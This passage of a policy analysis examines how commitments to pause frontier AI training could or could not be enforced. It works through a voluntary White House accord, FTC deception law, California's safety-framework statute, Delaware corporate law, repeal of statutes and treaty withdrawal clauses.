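The White House accord of 29 September is no easier to enforce. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic signed it, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but not for a pause. According to AI Central, the accord is 308 words long and contains no penalties.

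The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and AI Central reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over their disclosures and their containment of AI agents. A company that promised to halt at some threshold while secretly planning to continue might be guilty of deception. But a deception case would be much harder to bring against a company that made the promise sincerely and later withdrew it in public, as Anthropic did in February.

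California law is more direct. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have created a similar national duty, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and would have let federal and some state attorneys general ask a court to order compliance. A written promise to halt training would then be enforceable for as long as it stayed in the framework. But companies might promise less, or put their stronger promises in a separate document, as Anthropic has done with its own policy.

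Shareholders are unlikely to enforce a pause, since they would usually lose money, and they might sue to prevent one. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Directors could reasonably decide that a pause would protect the company from a disaster or a lawsuit. Anthropic and OpenAI have even more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

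An irrevocable commitment to pause is legally riskier than a decision to pause now. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce terms that made a merger certain to go through, because the directors had left themselves no way to respond to a better offer. The case may not apply to a pause in training, since it was about selling a company and directors routinely sign long contracts. But cautious lawyers would probably want a clause that let the board withdraw if its duties required it. Rivals would then be unsure whether a large enough loss of market share would allow the board to withdraw.

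### Can a government bind its successors?

One US Congress cannot stop the next from repealing its laws. An automatic pause written into law would still be hard to cancel, because repeal would normally need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and any one of the three could usually block it. This protection is weaker when both parties want a change, as when Congress repeatedly softened the budget sequester's cuts. A pause that a company adopts as its own rule is easier to undo, since the board could cancel it in an afternoon.

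A president can also leave an automatic law unenforced. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services from 19 January 2025. The deadline passed without a sale. The next day President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times. An AI pause would be harder to ignore if state attorneys general could also sue to enforce it.

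Treaties usually let their members leave. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in 2019. American presidents have ended treaties without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to one such withdrawal. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, international law generally does not allow a member to leave unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, though no court could force a major power to stay.

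Six months' notice could be dangerous in an AI treaty, because GPT-6 Astra took about that long to train. A departing country should therefore have to observe the limits and admit inspectors until the notice period ends. The treaty could also prohibit withdrawal for a while. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change could not give notice during its first three years, and then had to wait another year to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but it could not legally do so until November 2020. His administration stopped carrying out the agreement long before then, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or chip controls that kept working after a government stopped complying.
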